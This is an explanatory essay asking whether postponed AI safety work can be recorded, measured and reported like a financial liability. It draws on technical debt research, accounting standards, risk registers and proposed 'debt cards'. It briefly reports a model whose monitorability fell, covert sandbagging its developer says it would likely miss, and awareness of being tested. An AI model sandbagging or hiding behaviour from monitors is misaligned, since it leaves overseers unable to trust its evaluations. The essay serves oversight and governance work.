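# Can postponed AI safety work be measured and accounted for like a financial liability?

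## What is deferred safety work, and why compare it to debt?

Deferred safety work is work that an AI developer needs to do to make a model safe, or has said it will do, but has put off until after the model is in use. It includes tests, repairs, safeguards and research. Software engineers have long called similar postponed work "technical debt", and some researchers now speak of "AI safety debt". Companies already report what they owe, including sums they can only estimate, so perhaps AI developers could record, measure and report unfinished safety work in much the same way.

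OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one example. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and known problems, OpenAI wrote that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, often by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. In another line from the card, quoted by the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra covertly tried sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Apollo Research, a safety lab, also noted that Astra showed more awareness of being tested, and said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

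In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol had. The company also put automated monitoring on all outside use of the model that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. OpenAI still released Astra knowing it had the weakness.

A ledger of such items would have one entry for the lost monitorability and another for the sandbagging that OpenAI would probably miss. Each entry would need to include which safety claim the weakness undermines, what would fix it, what the fix would cost, who has to do it and by when, and what protects people in the meantime. Estimating the cost is much harder than describing the weakness, because nobody can quote a firm price for a detection method that does not exist yet.

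### Four kinds of deferral

Unfinished safety work comes in several kinds, and they would look quite different in a ledger.

A developer may leave a known fault unfixed. *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) describes an example from a drone project at the University of Notre Dame. The software, Dronology, flew the drones and handed control to a human operator on request. During one test, a new operator had the throttle fully down at handover, and the drone dropped 30 metres and broke. The team wrote a new requirement that a drone should hover in place after a handover, but this was hard to reconcile with an older safety requirement that gave the operator immediate control. So the team trained its operators to check the switch and kept looking for a better solution.

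A test may be missing or out of date. Outdated tests are easy to overlook in machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the reason as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned system mixes its inputs and settings together, so adjusting one can shift the weight of all the others. A test on last month's version is therefore weak evidence about this month's. Apollo ran its tests on Astra but also learned little from them, in this case because Astra was aware of tests.

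Deferred safety work also includes safeguards that a developer has committed to but not yet built. Dronology's designers wanted it to control up to 50 drones at once and always keep them at least three metres apart. Early versions could fly several drones together well before the team had collision avoidance it trusted. To keep field tests going, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes and kept collision avoidance on its list of things to build.

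Finally, some safety work waits because nobody knows how to do it. Reliably catching a capable model that hides its abilities seems to be an example. More staff and money may help, but managers can't plan when someone will discover a method that works.

An engineer can usually estimate the cost of rerunning a test, and often the cost of repairing a fault. If the developer has promised a safeguard, somebody outside the company might also hold it to that promise. For an unsolved problem, there may be no usable estimate. Items can also move from one category to another. Once a researcher finds a way to catch covert sandbagging, for example, that unsolved problem becomes a safeguard that somebody still has to build.

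Safety engineers can already record some of this in safety cases and risk registers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the crash, the Dronology team expanded its safety case, adding a claim that operators check their switches and citing a training manual as evidence. Anyone reading it could see that the manual was being used in place of an engineering fix. A risk register is a list of identified risks, each with an owner, a rating, a response and a review date.

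### From software debt to safety debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the debt comparison while working on WyCash, a program for managing financial portfolios. The comparison dates from a 1992 conference report, according to Cunningham's own list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. Cunningham had to explain to a boss why the team should spend time reworking code that already ran, and chose a financial explanation because the product was financial software. Shipping early is like taking a loan, because the team gets something sooner. But the code reflects what the team understood when it shipped. Later changes take longer because they have to work around that outdated understanding, and the extra time is the interest. Reworking the code repays the loan. A team that never repays it eventually makes no progress, because all its effort goes to interest.

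Cunningham used the debt metaphor to describe shipping software based on a partial understanding, in code clean enough to rework when the understanding improved. He has complained that others read it as a licence for sloppy code. Similarly, a developer can come back to a safety gap only if somebody recorded at the time what was missing and why.

Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus a set of their own, many of which can't be seen by inspecting the code line by line. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbering and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model goes wrong because it still relied on them for some products. They wrote that "not all debt is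 bad", but that all of it needs servicing and hidden debt "compounds silently".

Both of these versions of debt lead mostly to lost time and money, and mostly for the organisation that did the borrowing. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser instead defined safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team ship a working release without meeting its safety requirements. The Dronology team could track this debt against a written list of safety requirements, and at the end of each short cycle of work, a "Safety Master" led a review of what remained open. If the team had built a feature without implementing all of its safety requirements, the release could not count as safe, even with a temporary rule such as the ban on overlapping routes. The method keeps a clear record of the debt, but the evidence that it works is thin because its inventors tried it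 on their own project.

By July 2026 the literature was large enough for a review. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of AI technical debt, which they linked to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. The review catalogues types of debt but does not measure how much a given company owes. It also classes the 2015 Google paper as a conceptual essay, so that paper's line about silent compounding is best read as the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a measured result.

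The proposal closest to accounting is *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026), a position paper that reports no experiment. It argues that developers of the most advanced systems are quickly accumulating safety debt because, in the race for new capabilities, they often choose safety measures that will not scale to stronger and less transparent models. It proposes that developers track this debt in a register of "debt cards", which tie safety claims to evidence and decisions.

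### Principal, interest and exposure

Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt as "the cost of closing the accumulated gaps" between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. A safety gap is a difference between the safeguards or evidence a system has and those its safety claims require. The debt at a given time is the total cost of closing these gaps.

The principal is the work it would have taken to close a gap when it arose. If a developer releases a chatbot without testing whether its safeguards work in Swahili, and the test would have taken ten days, the principal is ten days of work.

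Interest is the rate at which that cost changes. Six months later the developer has connected the chatbot to email and payments, the test has to cover those as well, and it now takes sixteen days. The interest has averaged one day a month. It can also be negative. If another laboratory had published a ready-made Swahili test in the meantime, the job might have shrunk to four days. (Cunningham's interest was a little different: the drag on daily work while the debt is outstanding. The running cost of a stopgap, such as extra monitoring, would be interest in that older sense.)

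Exposure is the probability of harm while the gap stays open, multiplied by the size of the harm. If the untested safeguard has a 1 in 500 chance of failing and causing $5 million of damage within a year, the exposure for that year is $10,000.

Let *C*(*t*) be the cost of closing a gap at time *t* after it arose. The principal is *C*(0) and the interest is the rate of change of *C*(*t*). The safety debt is the sum of *C*(*t*) over all open gaps, less any saving where one repair closes two of them. Exposure, which is probability times harm (*p* × *H*), is not part of that sum.

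Keeping exposure separate matters because a gap that is easy to close can be very dangerous to leave open. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Removing old code usually takes little work, so a ledger that ranked items by the effort needed to fix them could easily have put this code near the bottom.

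The definition's weakness is the word "needs", because somebody has to decide what safety approach a system needs before anyone can say how far short it falls. If the standard is the developer's own safety claims, a company that claims little will appear to have little debt. An outside standard avoids that problem, but people have to agree on it. The Dronology team avoided the difficulty by writing down the requirements first and then counting the missing ones.

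### How AI differs from ordinary software

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why AI safety debt is harder to manage than the software kind.

Capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, so a gap can open or widen even when the safeguard stays the same. The Dronology team ran into a small version of this. It had a sensible rule that a drone told to return should fly back to where it took off. Then the rescue workers asked to launch from a boat, which would probably have moved by the time the drone came back. The same rule would now land the drone in the river or, because of satellite positioning errors, on someone aboard. The team caught the problem because it reviewed hazards before each cycle of work. A general-purpose AI model has far more users than a drone has operators, and its developer cannot approve each new use in advance.

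Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. A software team that decides to fix its technical debt generally knows what work is needed, even if it is tedious, whereas an AI developer may sincerely want to close a safety gap and have no method for doing so.

The third difference from ordinary software debt is that the harm falls largely on third parties. When a software team takes a shortcut, its own work slows down, which gives it some reason to stop. That reason is much weaker when strangers bear the loss. Other dangerous technologies also put third parties at risk, as when a drone falls on bystanders.

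Lastly, adversaries and AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps. Messy code has no intent, but an attacker who learns of a weak safeguard will look for the moment when exploiting it does the most damage. A model with aims of its own might do the same, which is why OpenAI's remark about covert sandbagging is worrying. Averages from past accidents are a poor guide to exposure when an attacker or model may choose when and where to cause harm. A public ledger is also awkward, because a detailed list of open gaps would help anyone trying to exploit them.

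### When it makes sense to wait

Some deferral is rational. Certain hazards only show up in use, as the throttle problem did, so a developer can't finish all safety work before release. Costs may fall as tools improve. A system may be retired before a gap matters, in which case the work is never needed unless the next model inherits the gap. Staff time is also limited, so it is better spent first where exposure is highest. Before a public river-rescue demonstration, six members of the Dronology team listed 66 potential hazards in about two and a half hours. They left most of the hardware hazards, such as broken propellers, to preflight inspections, checklists and outside bodies. They postponed landing on the boat, so the drones could take off from it but had to land at a safe spot on the river bank.

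That last decision is a good one because the team cut the exposure when it postponed the work. Deferral is much harder to defend when the system goes into full use with nothing in place of the missing safeguard. It may also be rational only for the party that defers. A developer that earns revenue from an early release while others bear most of the risk will want to postpone the work for longer than those others would.

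Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, warns in *Technical Debt* that the debt metaphor often misleads even for ordinary software, because the dynamics do not really match those of a loan. He argues that teams that cut quality to go faster end up going slower within weeks. Postponed safety work has to pass three tests to resemble a financial liability in more than name. First, there must be an obligation, meaning that the developer owes the work to somebody and could not just drop it. Accounting rules set conditions for that, and a private plan to run a test one day may not meet them. Second, it must be possible to measure the work closely enough that two competent people would arrive at similar figures. Third, the debt must grow. A list that gets longer because developers keep releasing models with new gaps is growing in one sense. Compounding is a stronger claim, that the debt grows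 in proportion to what has already accumulated, and it needs separate evidence.

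## When do accounting rules treat postponed work as a liability?

Accounting rules usually don't treat postponed work as a liability. A company that has to clean up a field it polluted has a liability, but one that has put off maintaining its machines generally doesn't, even when the law requires the maintenance and the deadline has passed. Accountants distinguish the consequences of what a company has already done from the costs of continuing to operate, and most deferred AI safety work looks like a cost of continuing to operate.

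A company can book an uncertain obligation (put an amount on the balance sheet), disclose it (describe it in the notes to the accounts), or leave it out. Companies in much of the world follow the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose relevant rule is *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, or IAS 37. American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, follow the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose rule for uncertain losses is ASC 450.

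### The conditions in IAS 37

A provision is a liability of uncertain timing or amount. IAS 37 requires a company to record one when it has a present obligation because of a past event, will probably have to give up money or other resources to settle that obligation, and can reliably estimate the amount.

The obligation may be legal, such as one arising from a contract or statute, or constructive, meaning that the company created it by its own conduct. A company can owe work without a contract if its past practice, published policies or specific statements give other people good reason to expect that it will accept a responsibility. It must owe the work to somebody else, although that can be the public at large. A decision that the board keeps to itself creates no obligation, so a developer's private plan to run a safety test one day is not a liability.

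The past-event condition is harder to meet. The company must have done something that leaves it no realistic alternative to settling an obligation, and that obligation must exist whatever the company does next. This excludes any cost the company needs to bear to operate in the future.

An outflow is probable if it is more likely than not. A company with many similar obligations, such as product warranties, judges them as a group, because a claim on any one warranty may be unlikely even when the company is almost certain to receive some claims.

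The IASB takes the view that a company can estimate a liability well enough to record it except in "extremely rare" cases, when it describes the liability in the notes instead. Two of the measurement rules would matter for AI research. First, if a repair would cost 1,000 if the first attempt worked, but there is a significant chance that it will take several attempts, the company records more than 1,000. Second, a company can't assume that a completely new technology will make a clean-up cheaper unless it has objective evidence that the technology is coming. Under the second rule, a developer that owed the public a way to catch covert sandbagging could not record a small liability because it hoped someone would soon invent a cheap method.

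A company has a contingent liability if the obligation is only possible or the company probably won't have to pay. The company leaves this liability off the balance sheet but has to describe it in the notes, with an estimate where practicable, unless the chance of paying is remote.

### The American rule, and what to do with a range

ASC 450 goes back to a 1975 FASB statement. *AU Section 337B*, from the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, excerpts that statement. It sorts future events by how likely they are to confirm a loss. A "probable" event is likely to occur, a "remote" one has only a slight chance, and everything in between is "reasonably possible". KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments, guarantees* presents the resulting rules as a decision tree. A company books a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is reasonably possible, or probable but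 too hard to estimate, the company discloses it without booking it. The company may leave out a remote loss.

The FASB attached no percentages to these words. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide for accountants, puts "probable" at 70% or more and reports that in practice "remote" means 10% or less. A company that thought it had a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would therefore book the loss under IAS 37 but only disclose it under the American rule.

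The two systems also handle ranges differently. Under IAS 37, a company with many similar items weights each outcome by its probability. In the standard's example, repairs would cost a seller 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one. The seller expects minor defects in 20% of its products and major defects in 5%, so it records 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000. Where every amount in a continuous range is equally likely, the company records the midpoint.

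ASC 450 gives the example of a company that has lost at trial but does not yet know the damages. It expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than any other. It books $3 million, the minimum, and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. If $4 million were the best estimate, it would book that and disclose a possible further loss of up to $5 million. Under IAS 37, the same company would book the midpoint, $6 million, if it thought all the amounts were equally likely.

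This difference would be large for anything as uncertain as AI safety. If the range widened to between $1 million and $11 million, the midpoint would still be $6 million, but the American figure would drop to $1 million. The reported liability would shrink only because the estimate had become less certain, and anyone who read only the balance sheet would wrongly conclude that the obligation itself had shrunk.

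Neither rule allows a company to record a liability for its exposure to future harm. Deloitte cites the FASB's example of a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company may be able to predict the cost of next year's accidents quite accurately, but it records no liability for them because they have not happened. The untested Swahili safeguard, with its $10,000 of yearly exposure, would stay out of the accounts for the same reason, even if the loss estimate improved.

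Accruing a loss in the accounts only assigns its cost to a particular year. The FASB warns that an accrual sets no money aside and offers no protection against the loss.

### Smoke filters and aircraft

The IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* apply the conditions to invented cases. In one, a new law requires a company to fit smoke filters in its factories by 30 June. On 31 December, six months after the deadline, the company hasn't fitted them. It must record a liability for any fines it will probably have to pay for running the factories illegally. It records nothing for the filters themselves, because it could still avoid buying them by changing the way it operates.

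In another example, the law requires an airline to overhaul its aircraft every three years. Even after two years of flying, the IASB says, the airline owes nothing towards the overhaul, because it could sell the aircraft. Instead, the airline depreciates an amount equal to the expected maintenance over the three years, so the recorded value of the aircraft falls as the overhaul approaches. The IASB treats a furnace lining that needs replacing every five years the same way.

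A model whose safety tests are out of date is somewhat like an aircraft due for overhaul, but depreciation only works if there is an asset to write down. If the developer treated training costs as research spending and charged them against profit immediately, there may be little or no asset on the balance sheet, and the neglected tests would not appear in the accounts.

American rules lead to the same result. Some companies used to forecast when an asset would need major maintenance and build up a liability in the years before. A company with a $9 million overhaul due in three years might have added $3 million a year to the liability. The FASB banned this "accrue-in-advance" method in staff position AUG AIR-1 because, as Compliance Week's *Liability debate ends more ethics training* reported, the method did not fit the concept of a liability.

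### When a published promise counts

A company can owe work that no law requires. In the IASB's example, an oil company contaminates land in a country with no environmental legislation, but it has a widely published policy of cleaning up all the contamination it causes and a record of doing so. The company must book the cost of the clean-up because that policy and record create a constructive obligation.

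The oil company had a liability to book only because it had already contaminated the land. Many AI developers also publish safety policies, but a policy alone would not put their promises on the balance sheet. The committee that interprets the IASB's standards made this explicit in a March 2024 decision about climate promises, which the IASB now prints beside the text of IAS 37. In the decision's example, a maker of household products publicly commits to cut its yearly greenhouse gas emissions by at least 60% within nine years and to offset whatever remains. It also publishes a detailed plan and takes other steps that affirm the promise.

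The committee concluded that the company records no liability when it makes the promise, even if everyone has good reason to believe it. The company never records a provision for cutting its emissions, because cleaner factories are a cost of future operations and it will receive equipment and energy in return for its money. But once the company has emitted gases that it promised to offset, it owes the offsets and has to record them as a liability.

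A promise to build a safeguard closely resembles the promise to cut emissions, because the developer is committing to run its business differently in future and will get a better system for the money it spends. A promise to repair harm would be more like the oil company's policy.

### The rule under revision

The IASB is rewriting the part of IAS 37 on present obligations. *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2024), a set of draft amendments and examples, splits the present obligation condition into three parts. The company must have an obligation, the obligation must be to transfer an economic resource, and it must result from a past event.

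The draft treats filters and aircraft the same way as the current rule but adds a reason. A company that buys smoke filters is exchanging resources, because it receives filters for its cash. It would be transferring resources only if it received nothing in return, as when it pays a fine. This distinction helps answer the objection that the freedom to avoid a cost, on which the current rule relies, is often not real. An AI developer, for example, is very unlikely to shut down its main product to avoid a safety requirement. In the draft, the airline has "no practical ability to avoid complying with the law", but it still records no liability for the overhaul.

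The filters make the line between exchange and transfer look clearer than it is. A company that has to remove an oil rig pays contractors and receives their services, but the draft counts this as a transfer because the company then provides the clean-up to others. Some commenters on the draft found the distinction unclear. According to the IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026), the board tentatively decided to explain it more fully and to expand the examples on dismantling assets. For an AI developer, retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably be an exchange, because the developer gets a better model. Tracing and compensating people harmed by an earlier model would be a transfer.

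The IASB has not finished revising IAS 37, so the existing version applies for now. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, all 13 members agreed on rules for government levies and on how companies would switch to the new requirements (IASB, 2026). They also discussed the draft examples but had no decision to make on them. The board still has to weigh the likely costs and benefits and consider whether to consult again.

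### Liabilities that grow on paper

Some work becomes a liability decades before anyone does it. In another of the IASB's examples, a company builds an offshore oil rig under a licence that requires it to remove the rig and restore the seabed when production ends. Building the rig creates 90% of the eventual removal and restoration cost, and the company books that share as a liability once the rig is built. The other 10% comes from extracting oil, so the company books it gradually as extraction proceeds.

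American accountants call this an asset retirement obligation. In the power industry, Deloitte's *Power and Utilities — Non-Nuclear* lists coal ash ponds, solar arrays and wind turbines among the assets that may create one. A company can't leave out a clear legal requirement, even if enforcement is unlikely or the date is uncertain. *Rule could force early asset booking* (2004) reported that when the FASB proposed tightening the rule that year, its staff wanted companies to record the liability and include the uncertainty about the date in their estimate.

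Because the payment is far off, the company records its present value, the sum that would grow to the full amount by the due date. If *F* is the future cost, *r* the yearly discount rate and *n* the number of years, the present value is *F* / (1 + *r*)^*n*. At a 5% discount rate, the company would record a clean-up that will cost $100 million in ten years as a liability of about $61.4 million.

A year later, the payment is nine years away and the recorded liability has grown by 5%, or about $3.1 million. Accountants call this growth the unwinding of the discount, and it continues at 5% a year until the liability reaches $100 million. The recorded liability compounds in the strict sense, but the company still has the same rig to remove at the same cost of $100 million, so the interest is zero in the terms used for AI safety debt.

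Discounting has a large effect over long periods. IFRIC (2018), an interpretation from the committee that made the climate decision, gives the example of a nuclear power plant that will cost 70,400 in an imaginary currency to decommission after 40 years. At a 5% discount rate, the owner first records a liability of 10,000. After ten years, if the estimated cost hasn't changed, the liability would be about 16,300.

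IAS 37 requires companies to disclose how much a liability has grown through the passage of time, separately from other additions. Suppose that after one year the company in the first example learns that the clean-up will cost $110 million. The liability rises by $9.5 million to about $70.9 million, with $3.1 million of the increase due to the passage of time and $6.4 million due to the more expensive work. A ledger of safety gaps would need the same separation, because only the second kind of increase is evidence that the work has become harder, whether because of delay or something else.

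Discounting also makes a liability look smaller when the work is delayed. In one of the IASB's examples, a company has recorded a provision of 300 million for decommissioning in 60 to 70 years, at a discount rate of 2%. If the work were delayed by another 40 years, the provision would fall to 136 million. That makes sense for a bill, since money can earn a return in the meantime, but it would be a poor way to treat a safety gap that exposes people to harm for the extra 40 years.

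The figure also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, the $100 million clean-up would go on the balance sheet at $74.4 million instead of $61.4 million. The IASB's planned changes would require a rate that reflects only the time value of money, so a company could not reduce the liability to reflect the chance that it fails to pay. The IASB reports that most respondents supported this, but several Canadian oil and gas companies objected. The proposed rate is lower than the American one, so they would have to report larger liabilities than their US competitors.

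### The government's repair backlog

US federal accounting offers a more promising model for postponed AI safety work. Federal agencies estimate the cost of maintenance and repairs that they should have done, or had scheduled, but put off. They publish the estimate as supplementary information and do not record it as a liability. The latest estimate, in the U.S. Treasury's *Other Claims for Refunds* (2026), was $390.6 billion as of 30 September 2025, up from $369.6 billion a year earlier. About $354 billion of that was for property, plant and equipment, and most of the rest was for heritage assets.

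The agencies estimated these figures using condition assessment surveys, in which inspectors examine the assets and estimate the cost of repairing the defects they find. The surveys require a standard of acceptable condition, but no proof of an obligation or a past event. Using them for AI would therefore bring back the problem of deciding what safety approach a system "needs". The method also suits familiar repairs, such as a new roof, better than unsolved research problems. The backlog grew by about 6% in a year, which could reflect higher prices, newly inspected assets or further decay, among other causes, and the total alone doesn't show which.

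Still, the government can publish a large and fairly uncertain estimate without deciding whether the amount is a debt. A similar estimate seems feasible for tests an AI developer has postponed or repairs it knows how to make.

### Four AI cases

The standards contain no examples about AI safety, so the verdicts in this table are inferred by analogy from their other examples. An auditor reading a real contract might reach different verdicts.

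| Case | Payments for past events | Safety work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled lawsuit | Booked | Omitted |
| Known, unfixed weakness | None, unless it may already have caused harm | Omitted |
| Safeguard promised in a published policy | None, unless the promise covers harm already done | Omitted |
| Fix ordered by a regulator | Fines booked or disclosed, depending on how likely they are | Omitted |

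Suppose an AI developer settles a lawsuit by agreeing to pay $20 million and to spend $5 million on better age checks. It records the $20 million immediately. The age checks are probably a future cost of doing business, so its accounts would not yet show anything for them, even though they are meant to prevent further harm. Deloitte describes a similar case in which tobacco companies settled with a government by agreeing to make payments based on their future market share. A company that left the industry would owe nothing more, so each company records its share only as it makes the sales.

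A known weakness, such as the loss of monitorability that OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra, is a risk of future harm, so it would not appear in the accounts, just as the vehicle fleet's future accidents do not. A company selling shares may have to describe such a weakness in its prospectus, as Anthropic's prospectus describes risks, but a prospectus is separate from the accounts and follows different rules.

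The answer changes if the weakness may already have hurt someone. The IASB gives an example in which ten people die after a wedding, possibly from food that a company sold. In the first year the company's lawyers think it will probably win in court, so it discloses a contingent liability. In the second year they think it will probably lose, so it records a provision. The same treatment would apply to an AI developer facing a claim over a past incident. Under American rules, however, if the victims have shown no sign of knowing that they have a claim, the company need not disclose the matter unless they will probably make one. This could matter a good deal for AI, because harm from an AI system may be hard to trace to its source.

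The reasoning of the climate decision applies to a safeguard promised in a published policy, such as one of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The developer records no liability when it makes the promise or if it misses its own deadline. But if a developer has a policy of compensating people whose files its AI agents destroy, and has kept to it, each new accident creates a liability. A contract could also create a liability. A manufacturer that gives a three-year warranty records the expected cost of repairing defects in the products it has already sold, and a developer that gave its customers a comparable warranty on its safeguards might have to do the same.

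The rule is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. An airline can sell its aircraft, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. Releasing a flawed model this way is closer to contaminating land, though it would create a liability only if the developer had an obligation to clean up. If the developer had publicly promised to supply a fix for any dangerous flaw in a released model, and had kept such promises before, there would be a reasonable argument for recording the cost of the fix as a liability.

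Finally, suppose a regulator orders a developer to make an $8 million repair to a safeguard by June. The deadline passes with the work undone, and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance of a $2 million fine. As in the smoke-filter example, it books nothing for the repair. Under IAS 37, it books the $2 million fine. Under American rules, if it takes 70% as the threshold, it discloses the fine but doesn't book it. Its balance sheet therefore shows at most $2 million, even though $8 million of legally required safety work is undone.

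The wording of a law or an order could change that result. In 2022 the interpretations committee considered a scheme that gives carmakers negative credits if their vehicles exceed an emissions target and requires them to cancel those credits out with positive ones. It concluded that a carmaker can have a liability as soon as it has produced the cars that exceed the target, because the obligation comes from past production. An order to close a safety gap creates no such liability, but a charge for each month a model had already run with the gap open probably would create one, and the liability would grow with each month of delay.

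## What can a register of safety gaps record?

A developer can register any safety gap it knows about, even one that would never appear in the company's accounts, because nobody has to show that the company owes the work to anyone. A good entry records which safety claim the gap weakens, who is responsible for it, what that person decided and how the gap is changing. A register is much less reliable as a measure of how unsafe the whole system is, since it leaves out gaps nobody has found and its entries can't simply be added together.

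### Risk registers and their grids

In an ordinary risk register, the owner of each risk rates its likelihood and its impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings to get a score. Many organisations plot the ratings on a coloured grid, called a risk matrix, and deal with the highest scores first.

Suppose a likelihood of 4 means a 5% to 25% chance within a year, and a likelihood of 1 means less than 0.2%. An impact of 2 means $100,000 to $1 million of harm, a 3 means $1 million to $10 million, and a 5 means over $100 million. Four invented gaps would then score as follows.

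| Gap | Chance in a year | Harm | Score | Exposure (chance × harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | $1.2 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $72,000 |
| B | 24% | $9 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $2.16 million |
| C | 24% | $900,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $216,000 |
| D | 0.1% | $50 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $50 million |

Gaps A and B rank equally, although B has 30 times the exposure of A. A ranks above C, which has three times A's exposure. D ranks last, although its exposure is about 20 times that of the other three combined.

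The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied these errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a grid from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

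Grids do worst when the most severe harms are also the rarest. Cox found that in such cases they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic AI risks may well follow this pattern, so a developer that ranked its safety gaps on a grid could address them in nearly the reverse of the right order.

The developer could avoid the grid by recording its estimates directly, but it may have very little basis for them. Nobody can measure a 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster that has never happened. A range would better reflect this uncertainty. If the yearly chance of D is between 0.01% and 1%, its exposure is between $5 million and $500 million, which is extremely vague but still enough to put D first.

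Even with better arithmetic, the ratings depend on judgement. Cox pointed out that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk, and that little rigorous research had tested whether grids improve decisions.

### The debt card

Wallich and Douglas's debt card is a different kind of entry. Its first field states a safety claim that the developer relies on, and its second lists the evidence for that claim and the limits of that evidence, such as languages that a test left out.

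The third field, trajectory, records how the gap is likely to change, perhaps because the developer plans to add tools or enter new markets. The fourth records exposure, and the fifth records the decision, with an owner and a date. The developer might release the model anyway, add a temporary safeguard, or hold the release until the gap is closed.

The last field is for a review of the forecast. The owner of a debt card has to compare a written prediction with what happened, whereas the owner of an ordinary register entry can complete a review by confirming last quarter's rating. After a few dozen cards, a developer could see whether it habitually underestimates how quickly its gaps grow, which would be useful to know before the next release.

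Wallich and Douglas illustrate the method by comparing the cards for a chatbot before and after it becomes an agent, a system that can use tools to carry out tasks. The chatbot whose safeguards nobody tested in Swahili also becomes an agent when its developer connects it to email and payments. Its two cards might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Chatbot, January | Agent, July |
|---|---|---|
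| Claim relied on | It refuses dangerous requests in every supported language | It also refuses to send harmful emails or payments in every supported language |
| Evidence and limits | Tests in 12 languages, but not Swahili | The same tests, all run before it had tools |
| Trajectory | The missing test takes 10 days; forecast for July is 12 | The missing test takes 16 days; forecast for January is 22 |
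| Exposure | 1 in 500 chance of $5 million in harm within a year, or $10,000 | 1 in 100 chance of $10 million in harm within a year, or $100,000 |
| Decision | Release; product lead to run the test by July | Hold payments for an hour; safety lead to run the test by September |
| Review of forecast | Due in July | The test grew by 6 days, three times the predicted increase |

The evidence is the same in both columns, but the developer now uses it to support a much larger claim. The cost of closing the gap has risen by 60%, while the exposure is ten times higher. An ordinary register might have shown the same entry, "Swahili test outstanding", in both months.

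The second card also shows that the product lead missed the July deadline. In response, the developer gave the job to somebody else and added a temporary safeguard. Anyone reading the cards in September could check whether those changes worked.

### The containment test

The one-hour hold on payments is only useful if somebody can catch a bad payment within the hour. Wallich and Douglas give a containment test for this. A developer can contain a failure only if the harm takes longer to happen than detection and response combined:

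*T*(harm) > *T*(detection) + *T*(response)

Suppose the January chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that take at least 48 hours to act on. Staff review the conversation logs every 24 hours and need another 6 hours to block the account and alert the police. They would finish within 30 hours, so the chatbot passes.

The July agent can complete a payment in 2 minutes. An automatic alarm goes off after 1 minute, but the engineer on duty needs another 20 minutes to stop the agent. The agent fails because detection and response take 21 minutes, longer than the 2 minutes it needs to cause harm. With the one-hour hold, causing harm takes 62 minutes, so the agent passes.

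The result depends on which response time the developer enters. If the engineer takes three hours to respond at night, detection and response take 181 minutes and the agent fails again. Averaging the day and night response times would hide this failure, so the developer should use the slower time or run the test separately for each shift. The developer could also let the alarm stop the agent automatically. If stopping it took 10 seconds, detection and response would take 70 seconds, and the agent would pass even without the hold.

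The test only works for failures that the developer detects. If the alarm misses 5% of bad payments and 1,000 are attempted in a year, 50 would go through however quickly the engineer responds, even though the system passes the test. OpenAI thinks it would probably miss covert sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra, so there is no sensible detection time to enter for it.

Stopping a failure doesn't always undo it. The developer may be able to recover a payment, but it can't make people forget a private email they have already read. The clock should therefore stop at the first irreversible harm.

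Wallich and Douglas illustrate debt cards with an example but did not try them on a working system, and no organisation seems to have published debt cards of its own. It is therefore unclear whether busy engineers would fill them in properly or whether managers would act on them.

### The federal list of unfixed weaknesses

The US government has much more experience with a similar register. Federal agencies must keep a "plan of action and milestones" for security weaknesses in their computer systems. *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, describes how this works at the department.

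When an audit or assessment finds a weakness, staff assign people to it, rate its severity and how critical it is, set milestones, estimate the cost and schedule a completion date. They may then accept the risk and leave the weakness unfixed. To keep an old system with known flaws, for example, the department must document the reason and whether other safeguards make up for the flaws. To close a plan, staff need evidence that the repair worked. Reviewers check closed plans every month and reopen any that lack enough evidence.

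The required information includes a cost estimate and most of what a debt card's decision field would hold. It omits the safety claim that the weakness undermines and any forecast of how the weakness will change.

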